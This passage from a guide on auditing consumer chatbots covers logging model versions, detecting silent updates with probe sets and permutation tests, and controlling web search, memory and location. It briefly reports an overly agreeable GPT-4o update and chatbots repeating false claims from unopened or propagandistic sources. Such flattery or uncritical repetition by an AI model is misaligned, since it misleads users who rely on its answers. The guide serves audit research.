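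The retirements also prevented Sarkar from checking one of the study's own results. An earlier version had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the testing software was at fault, because it timed out after 60 seconds and some models reason for longer than that before replying. By then the host had retired the models, so Sarkar could not establish the cause and withdrew the finding.

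These were open models, so someone could still download many of them and run them elsewhere. That would test the same weights but not the service Sarkar had measured. Even this is impossible with a closed model. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003.

A model may remain available on one service after it has been removed from another. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but did not change the API at the time. When it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued with newer models. An auditor who reopens an old chat to ask a follow-up question may therefore be testing a different model from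 the one that wrote the first answer.

Teams that use the API should check a version's retirement date before choosing it, and finish any repeats before then. They should also save every answer in full. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could re-analyse them after the models were gone.

### Keeping a record for an app

Nobody outside the company can pin the version of a consumer app, but a good log lets later readers work out much of what the auditors tested. For each answer it should include:

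- the date, time and time zone
- the country, and whether the auditor used the website or a phone app (with the app's version number)
- the subscription plan, and whether the auditor was signed in
- the model label exactly as it appeared, or a note that there was none
- any mode or reasoning level that the auditor selected
- any notice about a usage limit or a change of model
- the full question and answer, with a screenshot

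Auditors are more likely than most users to reach a usage limit, because they ask far more questions in a sitting, and the chatbot may then switch models. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The smaller model did not appear in the model menu. A team that asked 50 questions in one afternoon could have received the first 30 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking and the rest from GPT-5.4 mini. Spreading the questions out avoids this, and a timestamp on every answer helps to reveal it.

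Some recent audits are careful about how they label the version tested. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, tested four chatbots on 1 July 2026 and reported ChatGPT as "displayed as GPT-5.5" and Gemini as "displayed as 3.5 Flash". This wording records what the team saw without claiming to know which model was running. The date also lets a reader work out that the test came about five weeks after OpenAI's 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao*, an audit of advice on a childhood disease, explicitly defined its test subject as the service that ordinary users received on 9 August 2026, not the underlying model.

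The team should also save the company's release notes, preferably in a public archive as well as on its own computers. OpenAI has two sets, one for ChatGPT's features and one for its models, and auditors need both. The notes are worth saving on the first and last days of testing and again a month or two after the audit, because companies sometimes disclose a change weeks after making it. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at some settings, including one it lowered by accident. It listed these changes in an entry dated 4 February, so an auditor who tested on 20 January and saved the notes only that evening would have missed them.

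An entry's date is also only approximate for any one account. OpenAI releases many changes gradually, so two auditors may receive the same update on different days. If an entry falls within the test period or just before it, the team should report this and check its own screenshots for a change in the label.

With these records, the description of the version in a published audit might read:

> We asked all questions on the ChatGPT website on 20 October 2026, signed in to new free accounts. The label on the screen was "GPT-6". According to OpenAI's release notes, which we saved that day and again on 30 November, free accounts received GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI does not disclose which dated version this was.

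### Adding a parallel run

A team can also send the same questions to a dated API version on the same day and have the experts rate both sets of answers. This gives a later team a steadier baseline, though it does not reveal which version the app was running.

Suppose experts rate 20 of the app's 50 answers and 18 of the dated version's 50 as problematic in October. The next April, the counts are 8 for the app and 17 for the dated version. If the raters had become more lenient, the dated version's count should also have fallen sharply, so a change in the app is the more likely explanation. Without the parallel run, the team could not easily have distinguished a change in the app from a change in the raters.

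The model in the app may not be available as a dated version. On 27 March 2025, OpenAI put an improved GPT-4o into ChatGPT and offered it in the API under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. It planned to bring the improvements to a dated version "in the coming weeks". A team that tested a dated version that day would have tested an older model than the one in the app. The alias would have been closer to the app, but the team could not have counted on reaching the same model through it later. Testing both makes sense if the budget allows.

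The app and the API still differ in other ways, including hidden instructions and filters. The provider may also retire the dated version before anyone repeats the audit, so the comparison works best over months rather than years.

### Checking the label "ChatGPT 3.5"

Auditors can also use release notes to check old audits. Hedrih lists "ChatGPT 3.5" among the versions tested in the Tiller audit in February 2025. That label is worth checking because it is much older than the other four (Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 for Meta AI, and Grok 2), which date from August to December 2024.

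OpenAI announced in July 2024 that ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Team users would get GPT-4o mini "in place of GPT-3.5". Nothing in the later release notes suggests that GPT-3.5 came back. The ChatGPT notes have four entries for February 2025, on the 6th, 14th, 21st and 28th, and none mentions GPT-3.5. The model notes list an update to GPT-4o on 29 January, the release of o3-mini on 31 January, and a preview of GPT-4.5 for Pro subscribers on 27 February.

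A free account that had used up its GPT-4o allowance would not have reached GPT-3.5 either. Digital Trends reported in July 2024 that such accounts would now drop to GPT-4o mini. People using ChatGPT without signing in were also getting GPT-4o mini by November 2024, according to the model notes. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, another study that used the free web versions of chatbots at about the same time, lists its version as ChatGPT-4o.

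If the Tiller team used the ChatGPT app, the GPT-3.5 label is almost certainly wrong. The answers probably came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or a mixture of the two, since 50 questions could have used up a free account's GPT-4o allowance. GPT-3.5 was still available through the API after July 2024, so the team could have used it there, but BMJ (2026) describes the five systems as publicly available chatbots, which suggests the app. Hedrih, rather than the team, may also have introduced the error.

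The error would not change the audit's count of problematic answers. It would matter to a reader who dismissed the ChatGPT results as coming from a 2022 model, when the model was probably much newer. It would also mislead a team that tried to repeat the audit by requesting GPT-3.5 through the API. A screenshot from February 2025 showing the model's name would probably settle which model was tested.

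## Checking whether the chatbot changed during or after the audit

Release notes and saved labels reveal only the changes that a company announces. To find the others, auditors have to test the chatbot's answers. They can send it a probe set, which is a small fixed set of inputs, before, during and after data collection. If the answers shift by more than they normally vary, the system has probably changed.

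### The prime-number study

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same inputs to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. One task had 500 questions about whether a number was prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four.

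Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They reported that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). On such a test, a model can score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that GPT-4's responses to certain prompts had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability.

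Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the study. In the revised version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step.

The criticism was right about the 2.4%. If half of the revised set was composite, the June version's 51% is roughly what a model would score by answering "composite" every time. But the March version's 84% is hard to explain by guessing, because a model that got 97.6% of the primes right would also have needed to get about 70% of the composites right to reach that score. The March version probably did some real checking that the June version skipped, at least with that prompt.

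Auditors should include questions whose right answers differ. A health probe set, for example, should mix true claims with false ones. Otherwise a chatbot that has only started to say "no" more often will seem to have become much better or much worse, depending on which kind of claim the auditors chose.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had named, so they already knew that the model had changed. An auditor who doesn't know whether the model has changed needs to measure how much its answers vary when it hasn't. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often a single version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. A 5% difference between two batches of answers might therefore appear even if the model hasn't changed.

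### An audit in the week of the GPT-4o rollback

The short-lived GPT-4o update of 25–29 April 2025 shows how a change to a chatbot can affect an audit in progress. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI blamed the model's excessive agreeableness on training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval. An audit like Tiller's would have been especially vulnerable, because an overly agreeable chatbot is more likely to accept a false premise in a question.

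Suppose a team had asked 50 such questions, ten on each working day from Wednesday 23 April to Tuesday 29 April. If the update reached its account on the 25th and stayed until the last question, 20 answers would come from the old version and 30 from the new one. If 30% of the old version's answers and 50% of the new one's were problematic, the team would find, on average, 21 problematic answers out of 50, or 42%, which is not the rate of either version.

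A team that did all its testing between 26 and 28 April would have avoided the mixture. But its 50% would have applied to a version that the public used for only a few days, and no later team could have reproduced it in ChatGPT.

The order of the questions matters too. If the first team had asked about vaccines before the weekend and nutrition after it, the chatbot would have looked worse on nutrition even if the subject made no difference. Asking the questions in random order spreads any change evenly across the subjects, on average.

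### Sending a probe set

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, shows what regular probing of consumer apps can find. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev sent two prompts twice a day to Gemini, Mistral's chatbot, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 (at two effort settings), each time in a fresh temporary chat. The prompts asked for a score, a confidence level and a short comment on each of 40 presidential actions and 15 imaginary reforms. Three of the systems changed during the month:

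- **Mistral.** On 27 September the company moved the account to a new interface. The average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, and average confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5. The main visible sign that day was a renamed option.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.** On six days between 18 and 24 September, the chatbot gave August 2026 as the end date of its knowledge instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, it went back to normal for a day.
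- **Claude Opus 5.** On five days between 15 and 21 September, its scores were closer to neutral and its confidence was lower. The length of its comments and the end date it gave for its knowledge stayed the same.

A team that probed only on the first and last days of the month would have missed both Claude changes, and one that probed every day but measured only length would have missed the Opus change. Auditors should therefore run the probe set in every session in which they collect answers, and include some probes that resemble the audit's own questions.

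Ten inputs are enough for a basic set. Five could ask for a choice with no right answer, such as a random number between 1 and 100, because each language model tends to repeat its choices and different models favour different ones. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. The other five could be short versions of the audit's questions, with a mix of true and false claims.

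The team should send each input in a fresh chat, using the same accounts and settings as in the audit. The wording should never change. Vasilyev reordered the items in each prompt every day, and every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The reordering was the most likely cause, and it made real changes a little harder to see.

Because the probe answers don't need to be rated, the team can count their words, refusals and choices the same day and learn of a possible change while there is still time to respond.

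### A permutation test with numbers

Auditors can use a permutation test to check whether two batches of answers differ by more than chance would explain. It works with almost any measurement, and a spreadsheet is enough to run it on a small probe set.

Suppose an audit collects answers for four weeks. The team runs its ten probes once every working day, starting the week before and finishing the week after. For each run it records the average length of the ten answers in words:

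| | Runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the audit | 182, 190, 176, 187, 185 | 184 |
| Third week of the audit | 201, 189, 207, 198, 205 | 200 |

The team chooses a statistic, a number that measures how far apart the batches are. Here it is the absolute difference between the two averages, 16 words.

If the system has not changed, which week a given run fell in is a matter of chance. In the permutation step, the team therefore pools the ten runs, lists all 252 ways of dividing them into two groups of five, and calculates the difference between the group averages for each. Only four divisions give a difference of 16 words or more: the real one, the one that swaps the 189 and the 190, and the mirror images of both. The p-value is therefore 4/252, or 1.6%. With larger batches, a computer tries several thousand random divisions instead of listing them all.

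Before looking at the data, the team sets the false-alarm rate it will accept, meaning how often the test reports a change when nothing has changed. At the usual 5%, a p-value of 1.6% counts as a detected change.

The team is comparing the first week with each of the five that follow. If the five checks were independent, testing each at 5% would give at least one false alarm in up to 23% of audits. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so a check now needs a p-value of 1% or less to count as a detected change, and the earlier result of 1.6% no longer qualifies.

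The correction makes real changes harder to detect. With five runs on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%, which occurs only if every run in one week is longer than every run in the other. If the team also tested refusals and choices, it would have 15 checks and a threshold of 0.33%, so five runs a week could never produce a significant result. The team should measure fewer things or run the probes more often. Running them twice a day would give ten runs on each side and 184,756 possible ways to divide them.

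The test assumes every run was equally likely to end up in either batch. That assumption is doubtful if all of one batch comes from a single afternoon, because answers can differ between days for ordinary reasons. Spreading the runs over several days helps. In a one-day audit, auditors can run the probes before the first question, halfway through and after the last, but they should treat the result as a rough check.

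Vasilyev applied the same test to daily values. For Claude Sonnet, there were 475,020 ways to choose six days out of 29, and fewer than one in 10,000 gave a difference in comment length as large as the observed one.

Auditors also shouldn't find the biggest jump in the data and then test it as if they had picked its date in advance, because almost any month of noisy data has a date that looks like a turning point. Vasilyev found the five unusual Opus days by looking at the data, so the reported p-values come from comparing all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the days after. This put four ordinary days in the unusual group, but 11 of the 12 measurements still differed at the 5% level. If no outside event supplies a date, the team can randomly reorder the days many times, find the biggest jump in each reordering, and count how often it is at least as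 big as the real one.

When the test detects no change, the system may still have changed by too little for the probes to show. Auditors should report how many runs they made, so that readers can judge how large a change the audit could have missed.

### Tests designed for APIs

Researchers have built more sensitive tests for people who reach a model through an API. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, work with whole answers instead of their length. For each prompt, their test lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions at which they have the same character. It averages these matches within the first batch, within the second batch and between the two:

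> statistic = (average within batch 1) + (average within batch 2) − 2 × (average between batches)

If one unchanged system wrote both batches, answers match about as often between batches as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. If the within-batch averages are 0.30 and 0.34 and the between-batch average is 0.25, the statistic is 0.14. A permutation step like the one above shows whether 0.14 is unusually large.

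The test needs only the text of a model's answers. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it typically caught 77.4% of cases in which the researchers had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its output. It also caught more than half the cases in which they had trained a model further with a single pass through 1,000 examples. Each check of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 services that Gao and colleagues tested gave answers that did not match those of the Llama models Meta had published.

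*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets far more information from far less text. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token and repeats this ten times for each batch. It averages each candidate's log probability within each batch, takes the average difference between the batches and applies a permutation test, because log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed.

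This method detected fine-tuning that adjusted the weights only once, after a single training example. In a test that removed weights from models, it reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing reliably detected a change only when half the weights were removed. Hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

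Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through one large broker returned log probabilities. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. When they asked four companies about some of the earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real.

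*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, comes close to this sensitivity using text alone. The method searches for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model keeps switching between the two words, but a tiny change in the weights can make it produce the same one every time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, the method flagged 8 of 53 services. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed that one of the flagged services had changed because the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

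The newest of these tests, from October 2026, is for people who reach a model through a broker, or relay. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five multiple-choice questions with no right answer, 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often the relay and a trusted source choose each option, and a formula combines the five p-values into one. For the four models with published costs, a check cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

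This check improves on Model Equality Testing for detecting when one model has replaced another, because it uses short answers and is cheaper to run. Miao and colleagues did not test it on small updates to the same model, so it may well miss them. It can also raise an alarm when only the hidden instructions or the randomness settings have changed. Such alarms are useful to an auditor, who needs to know about either change, but a nuisance to someone who only wants to identify the model.

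| Test | What it needs | Cost through an API | Smallest change detected | Usable in an app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, about 250 answers per batch | $146 a year, sampled hourly | One pass of training on 1,000 examples, more than half the time | Yes, but slow |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, sampled hourly | One step of fine-tuning | No |
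| Near-tied first words | Text and control of randomness | $2.20 a year, checked hourly | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | No |
| Relay test | Text, 250 short answers and a stored reference | 0.3–4.8 cents a check | Replacement of the whole model | Yes, with less power |

An app returns no log probabilities and has no randomness setting, which rules out the two most sensitive methods. The other two can work in an app because they need only text. They work with any settings, as long as both batches use the same ones. Collecting the 250 answers for one batch would take two sessions at the pace Wang and colleagues used.

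The relay test would lose some power in an app because Miao and colleagues compared each new batch with a stored reference of 5,000 answers, which few auditors could collect by hand. Hidden reasoning may also be a problem for tests based on short choices. Bruckner verified a model's identity from about 120 one-word answers with an error rate of 10.6%, but excluded models whose reasoning cannot be turned off, which apps sometimes use.

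For most audits of an app, the simple permutation test on daily probes is probably the best choice. A team with more time can add the five multiple-choice questions from the relay test. A team that is also testing a dated API version can track log-probabilities for that version if the API allows it, but this does not detect changes in the app.

The team should publish the probes and the raw answers. Someone who wants to rely on the audit six months later can then send the same probes and compare the answers. A clear difference is a reason to repeat the audit before quoting its figure, but it is not evidence that the answers have become worse. Gao and colleagues found that their statistic was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding test.

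### When a change appears halfway

A team that detects a change partway through the audit can split its results, restart, or report both versions. It should write down which option it will use, and under what conditions, before the experts rate any answers. Otherwise it could choose whichever option gives the most striking figure.

**Splitting** means treating the answers from before and after the change as coming from two systems. Vasilyev recommends this for the Mistral data, with the split between days 14 and 15 of the 30 days. It requires nothing extra and works well there because Mistral answered every question every day. In most audits each question comes up only once, so the two parts contain different questions. If the team asked the questions in random order, each part is still a small but fair sample of the whole set. If the team asked them subject by subject, splitting cannot separate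 the effect of the change from that of the subject.

Restarting the audit makes sense when the change comes early and looks permanent. A team that has asked 8 of its 50 questions loses little by starting again, and the new result will describe the version people are now using. The team should still publish the first eight answers and the reason for the restart.

**Reporting both versions** is the most informative option when the chatbot changes late in the audit. The team finishes the remaining questions and then asks the earlier ones again. Suppose the chatbot changes after 30 of 50 questions. The experts rate 9 of the 30 old answers (30%) and 10 of the 20 new ones (50%) as problematic. The team then puts the first 30 questions to the new version, and 13 of those answers (43%) are problematic.

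The new version's rate on the full set is now 23 of 50, or 46%. On the 30 questions that both versions answered, the rate rose from 30% to 43%. The apparent gap was 20 points rather than 13 because the last 20 questions were harder for the new version than the first 30. The 13-point difference amounts to only four answers, so it could also be due to chance. This comparison requires collecting and rating 30 more answers. The experts should not know which version wrote each answer.

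If the change is temporary, like those in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, the team can wait until the probe results have been normal for several days, then ask the affected questions again and base its main result on the usual version. It should report the answers from the unusual days separately instead of deleting them, because the public may have received the same advice on those days.

The probes may not show exactly when the change happened. If Monday's run looks like the old version and Tuesday's looks like the new one, the answers collected between the two runs could have come from either. The team should leave those answers out of both versions' totals and ask the questions again.

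## Setting web search, memory and location

Web search, memory and location can change a chatbot's answers even when the model stays the same. Auditors can control some of these factors and need to record the rest.

### What happens during a search

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed searches from beginning to end in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also ran tests through the API.

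The chatbot first decides whether to search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Hidden instructions affect this decision. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions but 478 under GPT-5.3's, so a company can make a chatbot search more or less often without changing the model.

If the model searches, it writes one or more queries, often adding words that the user did not type. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in the first queries to the conversation history and about 30% to the latest message, with some overlap. If a user mentioned Ohio ten messages ago, the model may therefore search for Ohio's deadline.

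A search engine then returns a list of pages, and each company's engine tends to return pages from different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

Finally, the model composes an answer from these results and from what it learned in training. It may do this without opening the pages. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and relied on the short extracts in the search results.

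The sources that chatbots cite change over time. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which pages of a website the chatbots cited most and measured how much of that pattern persisted. After two weeks, 40% of it remained for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. After ten weeks, 14% remained for ChatGPT and none for Perplexity.

From one day to the next, however, sources vary more by chance than by drift. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found that repeats of a prompt on the same day shared only 32–43% of their combined sources on average, about the same as repeats on different days. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same query and cited the same sites, their lists still differed somewhat. If two answers cite different sources,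 that is therefore weak evidence that the web has changed, particularly if the answers are only days apart.

### Search off, on or at the default

Leaving web search at its default setting supports a claim about what ordinary users get. The chatbot then searches the web when answering some questions but not others, so the auditor should record which answers used search.

The chatbot chooses which questions to look up and tends to choose the harder ones, so comparing the answers where it searched with those where it didn't does not isolate the effect of search. In tests by Amani and colleagues, an AI judge scored GPT-5.3's factual accuracy at 3.97 out of 5 on prompts where it had not searched and 3.50 on prompts where it had. When the researchers switched search off for the second group, the score fell to 2.81, so search had improved accuracy on those prompts.

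With search turned off, auditors can test a model's stored knowledge and its reasoning without help. This also keeps changes in the web from affecting comparisons, which is useful for tracking a model over time, but auditors can learn little about what users get when their chatbot does search. Some apps don't let users turn search off, and telling the chatbot not to search may not always work.

Auditors who force search on can support a claim about what the chatbot tells people when it searches the web. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) did this in the web apps of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, and archived the answers with their citations. Where there is no search switch, auditors can put "Search the web:" before each question, as *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) did through the API. They should then report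 that they added those words, since most users don't type them.

How much search helps depends heavily on the questions. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from BBC stories published the same day. On the questions about the US and Canada, models got 89–97% right with search and 51–61% without it. Guessing would have scored 20%. A large gain is unsurprising because no model could have learned that day's news in training.

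Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, found the opposite on 401 questions about social bias and safety. They asked each question three times in each of four conditions, using ChatGPT's app and API with search on and off, and finished within a week to limit drift. In the app, search lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 75.9% on the bias questions and from 85.9% to 84.4% on the safety questions. The losses were larger through the API, up to 8 points. Many of these questions call for judgement or already contain the facts needed to answer them, so search probably added little useful information and may have distracted the model.

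An audit of medical advice probably falls between these two cases, closer to the news case if guidelines have changed recently. *AusClinBench* found that search helped all ten models, which is consistent with this.

Teams working through an API can also freeze the search results. Walters and colleagues saved ten search results for each question and gave every model the same ten. This method supports claims about how well models use evidence and lets another team repeat the test later with identical pages, but it does not show what a live search would have found.

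### Separating a changed model from a changed web

Suppose a team asks a chatbot 50 questions four times each with search off, and does the same with search on. That gives 200 answers per setting. It runs the test in October and again in April. The table shows the share of problematic answers in October and two results that the team might get in April:

| | October | April, if the web improved | April, if the model improved |
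|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 40% | 39% | 20% |
| Search on | 34% | 14% | 14% |

With search on, the rate falls by 20 points in both cases, so a team that tested only that setting could not tell them apart. If the rate with search off barely changes, the improvement probably came from better pages, a better search engine, or a model that writes better search queries. If it also falls by 20 points, the company has more likely changed the model or its hidden instructions.

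Archived pages can help narrow down the cause further. In October the team saves the pages the chatbot cited, pastes their text into the prompts with search off, and rates the answers. In April it repeats the test with the same saved pages. If the live-search answers have improved but the answers to these prompts have not, the improvement more likely came from better pages or better searching than from the model becoming better at reading evidence.

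The team needs to paste the page into the prompt on both dates, because a model can use a pasted page more easily than one it has to find. In tests by Walters and colleagues, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated sports claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right page among search results, and in none when the page was in the prompt.

In 2026, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published its own fact checks of them, and again afterwards. Every model that had first identified a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real answered correctly the second time, but two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Some of the corrected answers cited the new fact checks, so web search probably caused those corrections. The others may have been due to chance, because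 Full Fact did not compare the answers with ones given with search turned off.

### NewsGuard's tests

The best-known claim that search made chatbots worse comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and tests leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the increase in false claims to the chatbots adopting live search, no longer declining to answer, and drawing on unreliable sites, some seeded by Russian propaganda networks.

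The rounds in between complicate this account. In the table, the debunked share for each August is 100% minus the other two figures.

| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Over the year, correct debunks rose along with false claims because the chatbots were answering questions that they had previously declined. Among answers that took a position, the false share rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, which is far from a doubling. The questions that chatbots declined in 2024 may also have been harder than the rest.

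NewsGuard's audits use few claims, and the claims change every month. An audit usually tests ten claims, each put in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to spread the falsehood. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) collected 330 answers, 30 from each of 11 chatbots. With so few claims, one unusually convincing claim can move the overall rate by several points. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20%, and a month later the rate was 35%. That 15-point jump is nearly as large as the 17-point rise over the whole year. The arrival of search is unlikely to explain it, because NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) notes that several chatbots could already search the web by March.

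Results for individual chatbots do not fully fit the explanation either. According to Euronews (2025), Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero to 46%, though it had been built on live search from the start. Mistral's rate stayed at 37%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also notes that companies had made two changes in the same year, giving chatbots access to the web and training them to decline fewer questions.

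NewsGuard's tests show that chatbots with search often repeated fresh falsehoods in August 2025. Bad sources very likely contributed. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the pro-Kremlin Pravda network's sites in March 2025, then began using the network's social media posts. But the tests do not show how much of the rise search caused. To measure that, NewsGuard would have had to test the same chatbots on the same claims in the same week, with search on and off.

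The figures for 2026 are somewhat lower. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January, across 11 chatbots and ten claims. In July, NewsGuard and NPR put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots, all with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. That test left out the prompts from would-be propagandists and counted muddled answers as failures, so its result is not the next data point in NewsGuard's series.

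### Accounts, places and languages

Many chatbots can carry information from one conversation to the next. After asking 30 sceptical questions about vaccines, an auditor may get a different answer to the next question than a new user would. Auditors usually turn off memory, leave custom instructions blank and start a fresh chat for each question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues and Encarnación and colleagues avoided the problem by not signing in, but users who sign in may get another model, so this also narrows what an audit can claim.

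A team that wants to measure personalisation needs at least four accounts. Two get one history and two get another, and all four ask the same questions at the same time. The difference in answers between accounts with the same history shows how much answers vary by chance. A difference between accounts with different histories counts as personalisation only if it is larger than that.

Location is harder to control because chatbots obtain it in different ways. Chen and Koudas asked 300 questions through the APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini, changing either the location stated in the request or the country of the internet connection. They sent every request twice to measure chance variation.

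ChatGPT followed the stated location down to the city and ignored the location of the internet connection. Without a stated location, it responded to 63% of "near me" questions by asking for a ZIP code or city. Gemini ignored the stated location and followed the country of the connection, even for questions such as "best robot vacuum", but did not distinguish between New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who only set the location field to Boise would therefore have tested ChatGPT for Boise but Gemini for the country of the auditor's own connection. The phone apps may behave differently because they can also use the phone's location.

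The simplest way to control for location in an election audit is to name the state in every question. But the audit then can't test whether the chatbot applies the right state's rules when a voter doesn't name the state, and the worst errors may occur in those cases. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

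*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the prompt or the hidden instructions stated a location, models brought it even into answers that had nothing to do with place. Auditors should therefore use the same location settings for every question, even when location seems irrelevant.

Language changes which pages a search finds. In the BBC test, accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their requests from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear. Location could therefore explain part of the Hindi gap, and a team studying users in India should send its questions from there.

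Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting both false claims and non-responses as failures. Chatbots do not always perform best in English, though. Euronews cites a test by the newspaper Les Echos in which Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods about France 58% of the time in English and 31% in French.

### Wording that steers the search

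A question that assumes something false can lead a chatbot to search for pages that agree with it. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in questions about real news, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 88% to 19%, and Grok 4's from 96% to 70%. Many users misremember details, so such questions belong in an audit, but the team should report their results separately from those for neutral questions.

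Instructions about format can also change a chatbot's answers. Most of Walters and colleagues' prompts required a final line with a verdict, and "cannot verify" was one of the options. Adding that line reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points. Asking for "reliable sources" or "peer-reviewed evidence" may also make a chatbot look better than it would without those phrases. Auditors should add them only if their imagined user would.

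### Answer keys with dates

In a prompt that gave the date as 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and cited an old article on PayPal's site to say that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

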